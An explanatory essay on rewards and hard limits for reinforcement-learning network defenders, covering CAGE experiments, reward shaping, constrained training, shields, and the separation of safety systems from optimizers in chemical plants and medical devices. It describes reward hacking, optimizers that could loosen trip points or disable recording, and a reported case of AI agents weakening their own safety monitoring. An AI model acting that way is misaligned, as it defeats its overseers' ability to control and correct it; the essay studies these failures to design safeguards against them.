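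The sparse positive reward can also provide too little signal. In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) removed the decoys and let the defender move first. This gives the attacker the last move in every step, so the network can end a step clean only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. With ten or more machines, the dense reward worked better. The 2026 study confirmed this for 50 machines, with 8.30 compromised under the dense negative reward, 12.68 under sparse positive and 14.31 under sparse positive-negative.

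The name "sparse" is a little misleading. Few states earn any reward, but a successful defender in the attacker-first setting earns its point at every step. This works in a cyber gym because each episode starts in or near the goal state, with a clean network, so even an untrained defender collects a few points before it loses control. Bates and colleagues give this reliance on the starting state as a limit on their result and don't claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere. A defender called in after an attacker has spread through the network might go a long time before earning its first point.

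### Wrong goal or poor learning?

The dense-reward defenders were trained toward the right goal but failed to learn to achieve it, so these results don't quite show that dense rewards give defenders the wrong goal. For example, when the attacker moves first under the dense negative reward, a defender that restores each machine as soon as the attacker takes it ends every step with a clean network and loses no points. The same policy is also perfect under the sparse positive reward.

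A follow-up experiment suggests one possible cause. In theory, adding the same constant to every reward in a fixed-length episode does not change which policy is best. But when Bates and colleagues shifted the sparse positive reward by various constants, performance changed a lot. PPO trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward, and in the standard software the two share a cap on the size of each update. If the estimate is far off, correcting it takes up most of the capped update, and the policy barely changes. After the researchers separated the two and tuned further, the shifts affected performance much less.

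Something similar may have held back the dense rewards, which ran to about −500 per episode in some settings. If so, a better-tuned optimizer would close part of the gap. On the other hand, the researchers got a similar overall ranking from a deep Q-network, an algorithm that works quite differently. It left an average of 1.12 machines compromised under sparse positive-negative, 1.48 under sparse positive, and 3.80 and 5.44 under the dense rewards. (Dense negative did win when the defender moved first, by 0.77 to 1.25 and 2.12.)

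The reason a reward fails matters a good deal when deciding what to repair, though it may not matter to an owner who has to use today's training software. Changing the penalties fixes a wrong goal, but it may do little for a program that can't learn to reach the right goal.

### A closer contest in MiniCAGE

The advantage nearly disappears in the more realistic gym. The sparse positive reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.35 for sparse positive-negative and 1.41 for the standard CAGE 2 reward. In the worst 5% of results, sparse positive did worse, at 3.11 against 2.02.

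The averages also hide two very different ways of defending the network. These are counts per 100-step episode:

| | Sparse positive | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Times the attacker had full control of the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Times it had full control of an enterprise machine | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Times it had full control of a user machine | 20.64 | 4.20 |
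| Restorations by the defender | 66.33 | 85.58 |

The policy trained with the sparse positive reward kept the attacker almost entirely among the user machines, where it can do the least harm. When containment failed, the attacker was more likely to reach the operational server and disrupt it. Bates and colleagues still consider this policy much better aligned with the goals of network security. They suggest that more tuning might reduce the disruptions. Alternatively, the best way to protect the server at all costs may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines and keep the attacker stuck near the server, but this seems untenable to them in practice.

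A factory owner could reasonably disagree, because the standard reward produced the better defender if an hour without the operational server is ruinous and the enterprise machines hold little of value. Sparse positive also makes a trade-off, since it treats a single compromised enterprise machine as equal to a stopped factory by giving both 0. That trade-off is harder to see because the reward leaves out the numbers.

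Adding a penalty for disruption didn't help, either. Sparse positive-negative subtracts a point each time the attacker disrupts the server, yet defenders trained with it allowed 2.56 disruptions per episode, about nine times as many as those trained with sparse positive. This again looks like a failure of learning, since nothing in that reward favors disruption.

The standard reward may also not have had a fair test. Defenders trained on it lost 0.99 points per step by its own scoring, or about 99 per episode. In the original CAGE 2 competition, the best entry that Kiely and colleagues report lost between 11 and 12 points over the same number of steps against the same type of attacker, and a plain PPO entry lost about 17. The entrants presumably tuned their programs heavily, and they competed on a version with more bugs. But Emerson and colleagues found that scripted defenders scored almost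 identically in MiniCAGE and the original, so the bugs probably don't explain the whole difference.

This affects one of the study's most surprising claims, that sparse rewards lead agents to restore machines less often (66 restorations against 86) without any penalty for restoring. But the standard reward subtracts a point for each restoration, so an entry that lost fewer than 12 points can't have restored more than about 12 machines per episode. The penalty seems able to produce a defender that restores sparingly when the training is good enough.

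### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards as hints to help a program find a good policy sooner. This practice, called reward shaping, can easily change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving toward its destination but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar case in which a robot soccer player receives a bonus for getting the ball, and the reward for touching it repeatedly can outweigh the reward for scoring goals.

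The same problem could arise in network defense. Suppose a defender earns 1 point for every step that ends with a clean network, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each restoration to encourage quick repairs. A defender that blocks every attack earns 2 points over two steps. One that lets the attacker take a machine and restores it on the next step earns 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, so the best policy is now to let the attacker in.

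Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of hint that is always safe. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. Whenever the program moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of:

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

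In the network example, suppose a clean network has potential 0 and a network with one compromised machine has potential −3. With no discounting (γ = 1), losing the machine adds −3 to the reward and restoring it adds +3. The defender that lets the attacker in now earns 0 − 3 + 1 + 3 = 1 over the two steps, while the one that blocks every attack still earns 2. With γ = 0.9, losing the machine adds 0.9 × (−3) − 0 = −2.7. Restoring it one step later adds +3, worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 at the start, so the hints still cancel.

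They cancel over longer sequences too, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. Only the potential of the starting state is left over, and the defender can't change where it starts. The long-run value of every action available in state *s* therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(*s*), and the actions keep their order. (If episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state is left over as well, so the designer should set it to 0.)

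Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy in some environment, so only potential-based hints are safe without knowledge of the particular task. *Reward Shaping* points out that the proof relies on an assumption about how the environment can move between states. A designer who knows the task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out all the reward changes that are harmless in a given task.

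A safe hint may still do little to speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several kinds of RL program, adding these hints has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. The hint works like an initial guess that experience can correct. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the speedup depends on the program's other starting estimates and on the task's own rewards. Adding a constant to the potential can make the hint more effective.

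For CAGE 2, a designer could base the potential on how many moves separate the attacker from the operational server. The defender would then get an immediate signal for pushing the attacker back, without relying on arbitrary reward values. Bates and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network.

The penalty for restoring a machine can't be written as potential-based shaping, because it applies to the action regardless of how promising the states before and after it are. Andrew and colleagues intended their penalties to change the best policy, because they didn't want a defender that disconnects everything. Potential-based shaping keeps hints to the learner from distorting the goal, but someone still has to decide whether disruption is part of that goal and how much it counts.

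### Advice for people who build gyms

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected advice from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. They recommend writing down how each reward follows from the purpose of the defense, looking for unintended equivalences between different states, and keeping rewards sparse where the program can realistically reach the states that earn points. Where it can't, they suggest training on small networks first and moving up to larger ones. The advice on sparsity isn't independent confirmation of the Turing Institute experiments, because it draws on them and two of the three researchers who ran them, Bates and Hicks, also helped write the guidance.

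The guidance on testing is easier to accept, whatever one thinks of sparse rewards. Hicks and colleagues want researchers to report which machines the attacker reached, how often, and how the defender responded, over several training runs. They would avoid fixed turns where possible, because real attackers don't wait for the defender to finish. Bates and colleagues would make random turn order the default and report the worst cases alongside the average. They also want ground-truth scores to be standard, but only in training and evaluation, because the scores rely on simulator records that aren't available on a live network.

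Hicks and colleagues describe the general goal of network defense as keeping a system running for its users while keeping its machines uncompromised. The sparse positive reward covers only whether machines stay uncompromised. Hicks and colleagues warn that without realistic simulated users, a defender may learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal traffic. Bates and colleagues' version of Yawning Titan has no users.

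A sparse reward could cover both security and availability by giving a point only when no machine is compromised and users can still reach the services they need. Somebody would then have to decide how slow a service can get before it counts as down. That is a judgment about how much disruption to accept for security, but it is probably easier to explain to an owner than the penalty for restoring a machine.

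## The case for hard limits around the optimizer

Any reward combines security and disruption into a single number, so a large enough gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Even a sparse reward lets a program trade one bad hour for several good ones. People who favor hard limits think some outcomes should be ruled out regardless of the gains elsewhere. A company that loses its database and its backup together may never recover, and no number of uninterrupted customer sessions makes up for that.

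### A limit that turns into a price

The usual way to add a limit to reinforcement learning is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as states, actions and rewards, with the next state depending only on the current state and action. The constrained version, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines it, adds one or more costs, each with a threshold. With one cost, the program looks for the policy π that solves:

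maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average, J_c(π) is the total cost it runs up on average, and d is the limit. The cost could be missed attacks or hours offline. Most training programs solve the problem through its Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The policy tries to make L as large as possible, while the number λ, called the multiplier, moves to make it as small as possible. In practice, the software updates λ after each batch of episodes, using a small step size η:

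λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's cost is over the limit and falls, though never below 0, while the cost is under it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that, for any fixed λ, the policy is solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns R − λC, the reward minus λ times the cost. Each unit of cost therefore reduces the reward by λ, and training finds the value of λ, so nobody has to choose it.

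In the ten-attack network, the strict threshold misses 1 attack a day, and the loose one misses 4 but blocks far fewer legitimate sessions. Suppose the owners want to block as few sessions as possible while missing at most 2 attacks a day on average. The program starts with λ = 0 and a step size of 1. Missed attacks carry no penalty yet, so it picks the loose threshold and exceeds the limit by 2, which raises λ to 2. λ keeps rising until it reaches 30, the penalty per missed attack at which the two thresholds score equally. After that, each loose day raises λ by 2 and each strict day lowers it by 1, so the program ends up with one loose day for every two strict ones.

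The average is now (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2 missed attacks a day, exactly at the limit, but every third day twice as many attacks get through as the owners meant to allow. A defense that stopped everything for four days and let in all 10 attacks on the fifth would satisfy the same limit. Constrained training bounds the average but not the worst day, which is its most serious weakness for anyone worried about disasters.

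The back-and-forth also happens in real training runs. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes the multiplier and the cost oscillating around the limit, and uses control engineering techniques to dampen the swings. In theory, the method converges on the best policy within the limit, given unlimited data. *ProSh* (2025) points out that Lagrangian methods give no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the resulting policy.

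Constrained problems are easier to solve when the model is simple enough to write out in full. Hammar posed one for systems that copy a service across many machines so that it survives the loss of some. Linear programming, a standard method, found the best response to a given attacker within a couple of minutes, even for 1,000 machines. Hammar also proves that, whatever the multiplier, some threshold strategy is a best response, so the limit preserves the simple structure that made intrusion response tractable.

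### Budgets for five defenders

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) tried constrained training on CAGE 4. In this successor to CAGE 2, five cooperating programs defend nine sections of a network for 500 steps. Each episode has three budgets: 50 restorations, 20 firewall changes, and 10 restorations with no alert in view. The multipliers work as above, with a step size of 0.01. If a team averages 355 restorations per episode, the penalty for each restoration rises by 0.01 × (355 − 50), or about 3 points, after one batch.

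| Defenders | Average restorations per episode | Episodes over the budget of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 355.4 | 100% |
| Limits | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Limits plus Silva's extra features | 48.2 | 13.8% |

All the defenders that Silva trained without limits went over the restoration budget in every episode. The limits changed that. The last row also shows that an average can hide overruns, since the average of 48.2 is within the budget of 50 but about one episode in seven went over it.

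One of the extra features gives more weight to the worst episodes in each batch. This ought to help with rare disasters but may do little for compliance, because it ranks episodes by reward, not by how far they exceed a budget. Another approach sets a limit for every state instead of the whole episode. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single multiplier is fundamentally ill-suited to that, since it has to weight violations in all states at once.

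Silva also added a hard stop that blocks any action drawing on a budget that has run out. A small gap remains, because five defenders act in the same step and could together exceed a budget with only one restoration left.

### Blocking an action before it runs

A shield is a program that checks actions and blocks the dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a learning program that controls the inlet valve of a 100-liter water tank, which must never overflow. Up to 2 liters a second flow in while the valve is open, and after each change the valve must stay put for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds at full flow can add 6 liters. A check that looked only one second ahead would let the program open the valve at 97 liters, and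 the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

To build a shield, engineers need an exact statement of the rule and a rough model of the environment. Software then treats the problem as a game against an opponent and works backward:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
2. If the opponent is to move and at least one move leads to a lost state, mark that state as lost too.
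3. If the defender is to move and every move leads to a lost state, mark that state as lost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The shield blocks any action that leads to a lost state and allows everything else. It can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or wait for the program's choice and replace it if necessary. If the shield always replaces the program's bad choices, the program may never learn to avoid them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep this second kind of shield running after training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for its own shields, which estimate the risk of each action and block those too much riskier than the safest one available. Shields have also become easier to build. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the model automatically for a set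 of simple grid worlds and can assume a worst-case adversary.

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, applied the method to a small network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. They set two rules:

- The attacker must never hold or have destroyed both the database and the backup at the same time.
- At least three of the five machines must stay in operation.

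Suppose the attacker holds the database and has a link to the backup, and two other machines are already offline. Isolating the database or the backup would leave only two machines running, which breaks the second rule. If the defender does anything else, the attacker takes the backup next, which breaks the first rule. Neither rule has been broken yet, but the defender can no longer prevent a violation, so a shield has to steer the defender away from this state several moves earlier.

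The full game has 150,000 states. One side must have a winning strategy in a game like this, so the calculation either produces a safe defense or proves that none exists. No amount of training can prove that no safe defense exists. Hsain and Almuhammadi examined five versions of the network and found that all of them were defensible.

They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other inside the shield. An average of 80.7% of the machines stayed clean on one layout, but only 22.7% did on another with a nearly identical structural profile. Both rules held throughout on both layouts. A hard limit protects only what it covers, so the owners still need a good reward for everything else.

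The proof also depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Hsain and Almuhammadi cap the number of machines the attacker can destroy, and they prove that restricting the attacker never makes a network less defensible. An owner who underestimates the attacker can therefore conclude that the network is more defensible than it is. The model also assumes that the defender sees the exact state of every machine. Hammar and Stadler's defender saw only counts of alerts and logins, which would often be too little information to determine whether it was about to enter a lost state.

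### Asking a solver first

Shields work out the lost states in advance, which gets harder as the network grows. Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, check each action as it comes up. They use a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a kind of program that determines whether any values can meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions at once. Their defender protects a simulated industrial system of 100 or 200 devices. It tunes the risk score above which it wipes and restarts a device, and how many detectors to run. Each step goes as follows:

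1. The learning program recommends an action, such as turning on a few more detectors.
2. The solver looks for a way to do this that keeps expected energy use under a cap and leaves a minimum number of detectors running on every device.
3. If there is no such way, the program gets a penalty and has to recommend something else before anything happens on the network.
4. If there is one, the action goes ahead and the attacker responds.
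5. A second check looks at the actual energy use and at the loss from wiping healthy devices. If either is too high, the program gets a penalty.

The trained defender beat the attackers in 99% of cases. The check before acting also helped the defender learn. Defenders with the check earned 17% to 70% more reward than those without it, depending on the attacker.

Dutta and colleagues say the design guarantees that the defender satisfies all requirements. That seems too strong, because the second check comes after the action. Owners would probably most like to cap the loss from wiping healthy devices, but here it only carries a penalty, like any other loss in a reward. The solver couldn't have checked this loss beforehand, because in their simulation nobody knows for certain whether the attacker has compromised a device until the defender wipes it.

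### Trying only settings that look safe

Sometimes an optimizer has to tune a setting on the real system, and then a bad trial can do harm before the search is over. Safe Bayesian optimization tries to keep every trial above a safety floor. Bayesian optimization in general fits a statistical model to the trials so far, usually a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a margin of error for every untried setting. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain how SafeOpt, the best-known safe version, adds the floor:

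1. Start from at least one setting that people already know is safe.
2. Use the model to put a lower and an upper bound on the score of each setting.
3. Count a new setting x′ as safe if some safe setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h. Here ℓ(x) is the lower bound at x, L is the fastest the score can change, and h is the floor.
4. Among the safe settings, pick out those that could be the best and those that could reveal more safe settings.
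5. Try whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds, update the model, and go back to step 2.

Suppose an intrusion detector must catch at least 90% of test attacks. At an alert threshold of 0.50, the lower bound on its catch rate is 96%, and the rate can change by at most one percentage point for each 0.01 change in the threshold. Every threshold from 0.50 to 0.56 is then safe to try. If a trial at 0.56 raises the lower bound there to 94%, the safe range extends to 0.60.

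*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a small drone, where a bad trial could mean a crash. However, the algorithm's safety guarantee depends on its confidence bounds. Theoretically sound bounds were often so wide that they could stop the search from exploring, so programmers replaced them with rules of thumb, such as two or three standard deviations. Fiedler and colleagues tested how this affects safety by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function. In 2,862 runs, it tried at least one setting below the safety floor.

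They also built a version with newer, tighter bounds that keeps the guarantee. This version still needs a number for how irregular the unknown function can be, which hardly anyone could supply in practice. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure such algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this number. An alternative called LoSBO instead bases safety on L, the limit on how fast the score changes. An engineer may well know L for a motor, but it is much harder to know for an intrusion detector. All these methods also assume that the function stays fixed, whereas attackers change their behavior.

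### Servers that the reward left out

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) compared changing a defender's reward with overriding its decisions. They used a version of CAGE 2 with 16 machines. The database, front-end and authentication servers were critical to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's data and services. The researchers removed these three servers from the reward but otherwise kept the standard CAGE 2 formula.

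The defender trained on this reward scored highest by guarding the operational server. Against an attacker that targeted the three critical servers, it lost 588 points per episode, while a defender that only watched lost 3,199. But its damage score, a weighted measure of harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, was 0.61, the same as the watching defender's. This is unsurprising, because the defender had no incentive to protect servers that didn't affect its reward. Still, real rewards also leave things out, usually by accident.

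The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Test-time shaping** leaves the trained policy alone and mixes it with a second policy that favors actions protecting the chosen servers. The defender picks each action with probability (1 − α) × (its probability under the trained policy) + α × (its probability under the protective policy).
- **Training-time shaping** retrains the defender with a bonus for each protective action. The bonus has a weight of 1.5 or 3 relative to the normalized CAGE reward.
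- **Adaptive shaping** switches between the two policies. It sets α to 1 if the attacker has hit one of the chosen servers and to 0 otherwise.

These results are for the availability goal, which covers all three servers, on the original network and on one with 61 machines. They are averages over five training runs.

| Defender | Damage, 16 machines | Reward, 16 machines | Damage, 61 machines | Reward, 61 machines |
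|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.63 | −9,248 |
| Trained on the CAGE reward | 0.61 | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 |
| Test-time, α = 0.5 | 0.15 | −1,947 | 0.14 | −17,833 |
| Test-time, α = 1 | 0.09 | −5,492 | 0.08 | −47,764 |
| Training-time, weight 1.5 | 0.11 | −1,007 | 0.61 | −2,173 |
| Training-time, weight 3 | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.61 | −2,938 |
| Adaptive | 0.08 | −1,842 | 0.08 | −17,074 |

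Changing the reward worked best on the small network. Training with a weight of 3 nearly eliminated the damage and gave up less reward than the adaptive rule did. But this remedy stopped working as the network grew. The defender trained this way chose a protective action in 89% of steps with 16 machines, 87% with 31, 6% with 46 and 0% with 61. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted to learn from as the number of possible actions grew. Neither of the other remedies requires the defender to learn the new goal, and their damage scores barely changed with network size.

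But in providing that protection with 61 machines, the adaptive defender lost almost twice as many points as one that only watched. (The lowest totals are lower than the printed formula allows. Even if all 61 machines counted as lost servers at every step, the defender could lose at most 36,000 points in 500 steps, so the software probably penalizes disruption more heavily than the formula does.) An owner willing to accept any loss to protect the three servers would accept this one, but most owners probably have a limit.

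Protecting confidentiality meant losing fewer points. On the small network, every remedy reduced the damage to between 0.27 and 0.29, and the adaptive rule lost 970 points, compared with 3,648 for test-time shaping at α = 1. For integrity, no remedy got the damage below 0.51, because the attacker could still reach the database server and the damage score gives confidentiality the most weight.

The best argument for the adaptive rule is that it doesn't lower the defender's score until someone attacks the servers. When the attacker ignored the servers, the adaptive defender with the availability goal lost 724 points and the ordinary trained defender lost 729, while test-time shaping at α = 1 lost 2,974.

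None of the three remedies is strictly a hard limit. The adaptive rule comes closest, because no gain in reward can stop it from switching. But it switches only after an attack has succeeded, and it detects the attack one step late. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest responding to early signs of compromise instead.

### Limits that miscount or leave nothing to do

A limit, like a reward, depends on a measurement that can be wrong. Silva's budget for unjustified restorations counts a restoration only if no alert is showing anywhere in that defender's view. While one machine has an alert, the defender can restore healthy machines without using up the budget, so it could have a reason to leave the alert unresolved. The main budget is also flawed because it counts restorations as a stand-in for downtime, so restoring a spare laptop uses up as much of it as restoring a critical server.

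Shields have the same problem in their model of the world. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something the model rules out, the calculation counts this as a win for the defender, and the shield guarantees nothing about what happens next. They reply that the model can be coarse and leave out whatever doesn't affect the rule, as long as it allows for everything the real system might do. This is a fair reply, since people can inspect a rule about two servers much more easily than a neural network or a reward with a dozen terms. But this approach works better for water tanks than for attackers, because nobody can list everything an attacker might do.

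More limits don't necessarily make a system safer. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that an inaccurate shield can discard the best action even when that action is safe. If the shield rules out every action, the program needs a default, which in Silva's system is an action called Sleep that does nothing. An attacker who knew about the budget of 50 restorations could also use it up with false alarms and then attack for real.

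Owners can use Hsain and Almuhammadi's calculation to check beforehand whether a set of rules leaves the defender a way to win, at least on a network small enough to model. For larger systems, Silva recommends audit logs and an escalation path for when a budget runs out. Presumably the escalation leads to a person, who would have to decide quickly, since the expert attacker in Hammar and Stadler's tests needed only eight minutes.

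## The case for keeping the safety function out of the optimizer's reach

A limit offers little protection if the optimizer can edit it. A cap of 2 missed attacks a day on a network also fails if the optimizer can turn off recording, because the count will then always be 0. The strictest position is that the system being optimized should have no power to change or disable the mechanism that restrains it, or to alter the readings that mechanism relies on. Even a shield meets this condition only if the learning program can't rewrite it.

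Engineers in chemical plants and refineries have followed a version of this rule for many years, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Two systems in one plant

A chemical plant usually runs two automatic systems. The control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. The safety system does nothing most of the time, but it shuts the process down if a reading passes a set value, called the trip point.

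Suppose a reactor's safety system trips at 180 °C, and the company installs a learning controller that it rewards for output. The reactor makes more product when it runs hotter, and every trip loses a day's production. If the controller can change the trip point, it will get more reward by raising that temperature to 190 °C. If it can't, it has to learn to keep the reactor below 180 °C.

Engineers call this field functional safety, which *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* defines as the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems and other risk-reduction measures working correctly. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard. According to the *IEC61508 Guide*, a safety-related system may be separate from the equipment's control system, but the standard leaves that choice to the designer.

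IEC 61511 applies the general standard to industries such as chemicals, oil refining and paper. India adopted the 2003 edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009). Under the standard, a company that combines control and safety in one system must bring everything that could harm a safety function up to the safety standard. To avoid doing this for its control system, the company must keep that system separate and independent enough that the safety system still works when the control system fails.

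The standard also defines adequate independence to mean that neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. The condition on programming access matters most here because it covers anyone or anything that can rewrite the control software, even when the motive is unknown. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents given routine coding tasks had weakened the company's own safety monitoring, and that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

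Several requirements in the Bureau of Indian Standards text follow from this definition. Operators can't change the safety software from their ordinary screens. If the control system has to send a value to the safety system, it may write only to specific variables, and equipment or a procedure should confirm that the right value arrived. Smart sensors need protection against remote changes unless a safety review permits them. This prevents tampering that corrupts a sensor's reading without changing the safety rule.

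The 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 restricts the use of AI in one case. If a company wants to use a general-purpose industrial controller for a safety function of the second-lowest grade, based on the controller's past record, it must show, among other things, that the controller uses neither artificial intelligence nor "dynamic reconfiguration". This requirement covers only one route to approval, so it is much narrower than a general ban. The later edition is iTeh Standards' *IEC 61511-1:2016+AMD1:2017 CSV*.

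### What a shared fault does

An independent safety system can make accidents much rarer. Under the 2003 edition, engineers must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours on average, or about every 11 years. If it fails exactly that often, the safety system misses 1 emergency in 1,000, and the two kinds of failure are independent, an accident happens about once in 11,000 years.

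Now suppose that 1% of control failures also disable the safety system, perhaps because both depend on the same sensor. Those failures alone would cause an accident about every 1,100 years. Making the safety system ten times as reliable would barely help, because most accidents would come from these shared failures.

An optimizer with access to both the control and safety systems could be worse than a shared sensor, because a sensor fails at random, whereas the optimizer could loosen the trip point exactly when it pushes the reactor hardest.

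The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, gives this kind of shared failure as the first of five reasons for separation. The others are more practical. Separation lets engineers change the control system freely, makes the safety system easier to test, keeps intruders out of it and reduces the amount of analysis needed. The association also describes four degrees of separation:

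| Arrangement | What the control and safety systems share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and they often come from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the workstation that engineers use to program both |
| Common | The controller itself, sometimes with separate processors inside it |

Integrated systems were increasingly prevalent by 2017, though there were still few common systems, so industry practice is looser than the strict position suggests. The association accepts these arrangements but says that cyber security risks grow with integration and that a shared workstation needs access protection. Defenders of separation would worry most about that workstation, because an AI agent with a login there could reach both systems.

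### Official advice on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because a model may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent a plausible but false reading or answer.

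CISA and its partners hold humans responsible for functional safety. They would limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and they want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They also prefer sending data out of the control network to the AI over giving the AI standing access to it. An AI that only receives data can recommend a new trip point but can't set one.

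The rest of the guidance is less strict. The agencies note that some modern controllers run small pretrained models for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state. They also expect that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. "Safety" in the document means physical safety, and the agencies mention autonomous defense of office and industrial networks as a possible use of AI. They probably wouldn't object in principle to a learned intrusion response, at least where cutting a connection can't hurt anyone. The guidance is also voluntary.

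### Changes approved in advance

US regulators have developed a middle course for medical devices. A company that sells software for reading scans may want to retrain it as new scans come in, and each significant change would normally need a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A December 2022 law lets the company submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that later changes need no new application if the company follows the plan exactly.

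FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025) device software sets out what a plan should contain:

1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make, how often, and whether software or people will put them into effect.
2. A modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and release each change.
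3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA divides the protocol into four components. Data management requires the company to keep test data separate from training and tuning data, and to prevent access to the test data during development. Retraining practices specify which parts of the software may change and what triggers a change. Performance evaluation covers the measurements and the pass marks, which the company fixes beforehand. Update procedures cover how the company will release the new version, inform users and watch for problems.

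The evaluation compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose a plan lets the share of tumors the software finds fall by at most one percentage point. If the company compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could lower that share from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original would stop the decline at the second update.

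If a change fails its evaluation and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if the cause was unrelated to the plan. Without that condition, a company could keep testing until a bad version passed by luck.

The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that companies limit the range of these updates. Changing the plan generally requires a new review, so the optimizer can adjust the device within the limits but cannot change the limits itself.

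An owner could write a similar plan for an intrusion detector. The optimizer might be allowed to move the alert threshold between 0.4 and 0.7, provided each new setting catches at least 90% of a set of recorded attacks that the optimizer never sees. A person would have to approve any reduction in the 90% requirement, and the list of permitted changes wouldn't include the recording switch. The recorded attacks are the weak point because attackers may well change tactics when detection improves, whereas tumors don't change their appearance when software gets better at finding them.

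### Slow approval

Few organizations could get a change to their defenses approved in the eight minutes that Hammar and Stadler's expert attacker needed. Defenders of separation can reply that people approve the settings, but the safety system acts on them automatically. An industrial safety system trips without human approval and, unless specified otherwise, keeps the plant in the safe state until it is reset.

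This reply works better for a reactor than for a network. Engineers can usually name a safe state for a reactor, whereas closing a company's gateway locks out every customer. Even in a plant, safe states can conflict, so IEC 61511 requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare at once.

Designers also have to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips, the industrial equivalent of a cap on false blocks. When the safety function is separate from the optimizer, people still have to trade protection against disruption, but they do so in advance, when nobody is under attack and the optimizer can't influence the decision.

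### Careless people and old settings

People loosen safeguards too, often for convenience. The standard was evidently written with this in mind. It calls for locks or passwords on bypass switches, a warning to the operator whenever part of the safety system is bypassed, and designs that minimize the need for a bypass while the plant is running.

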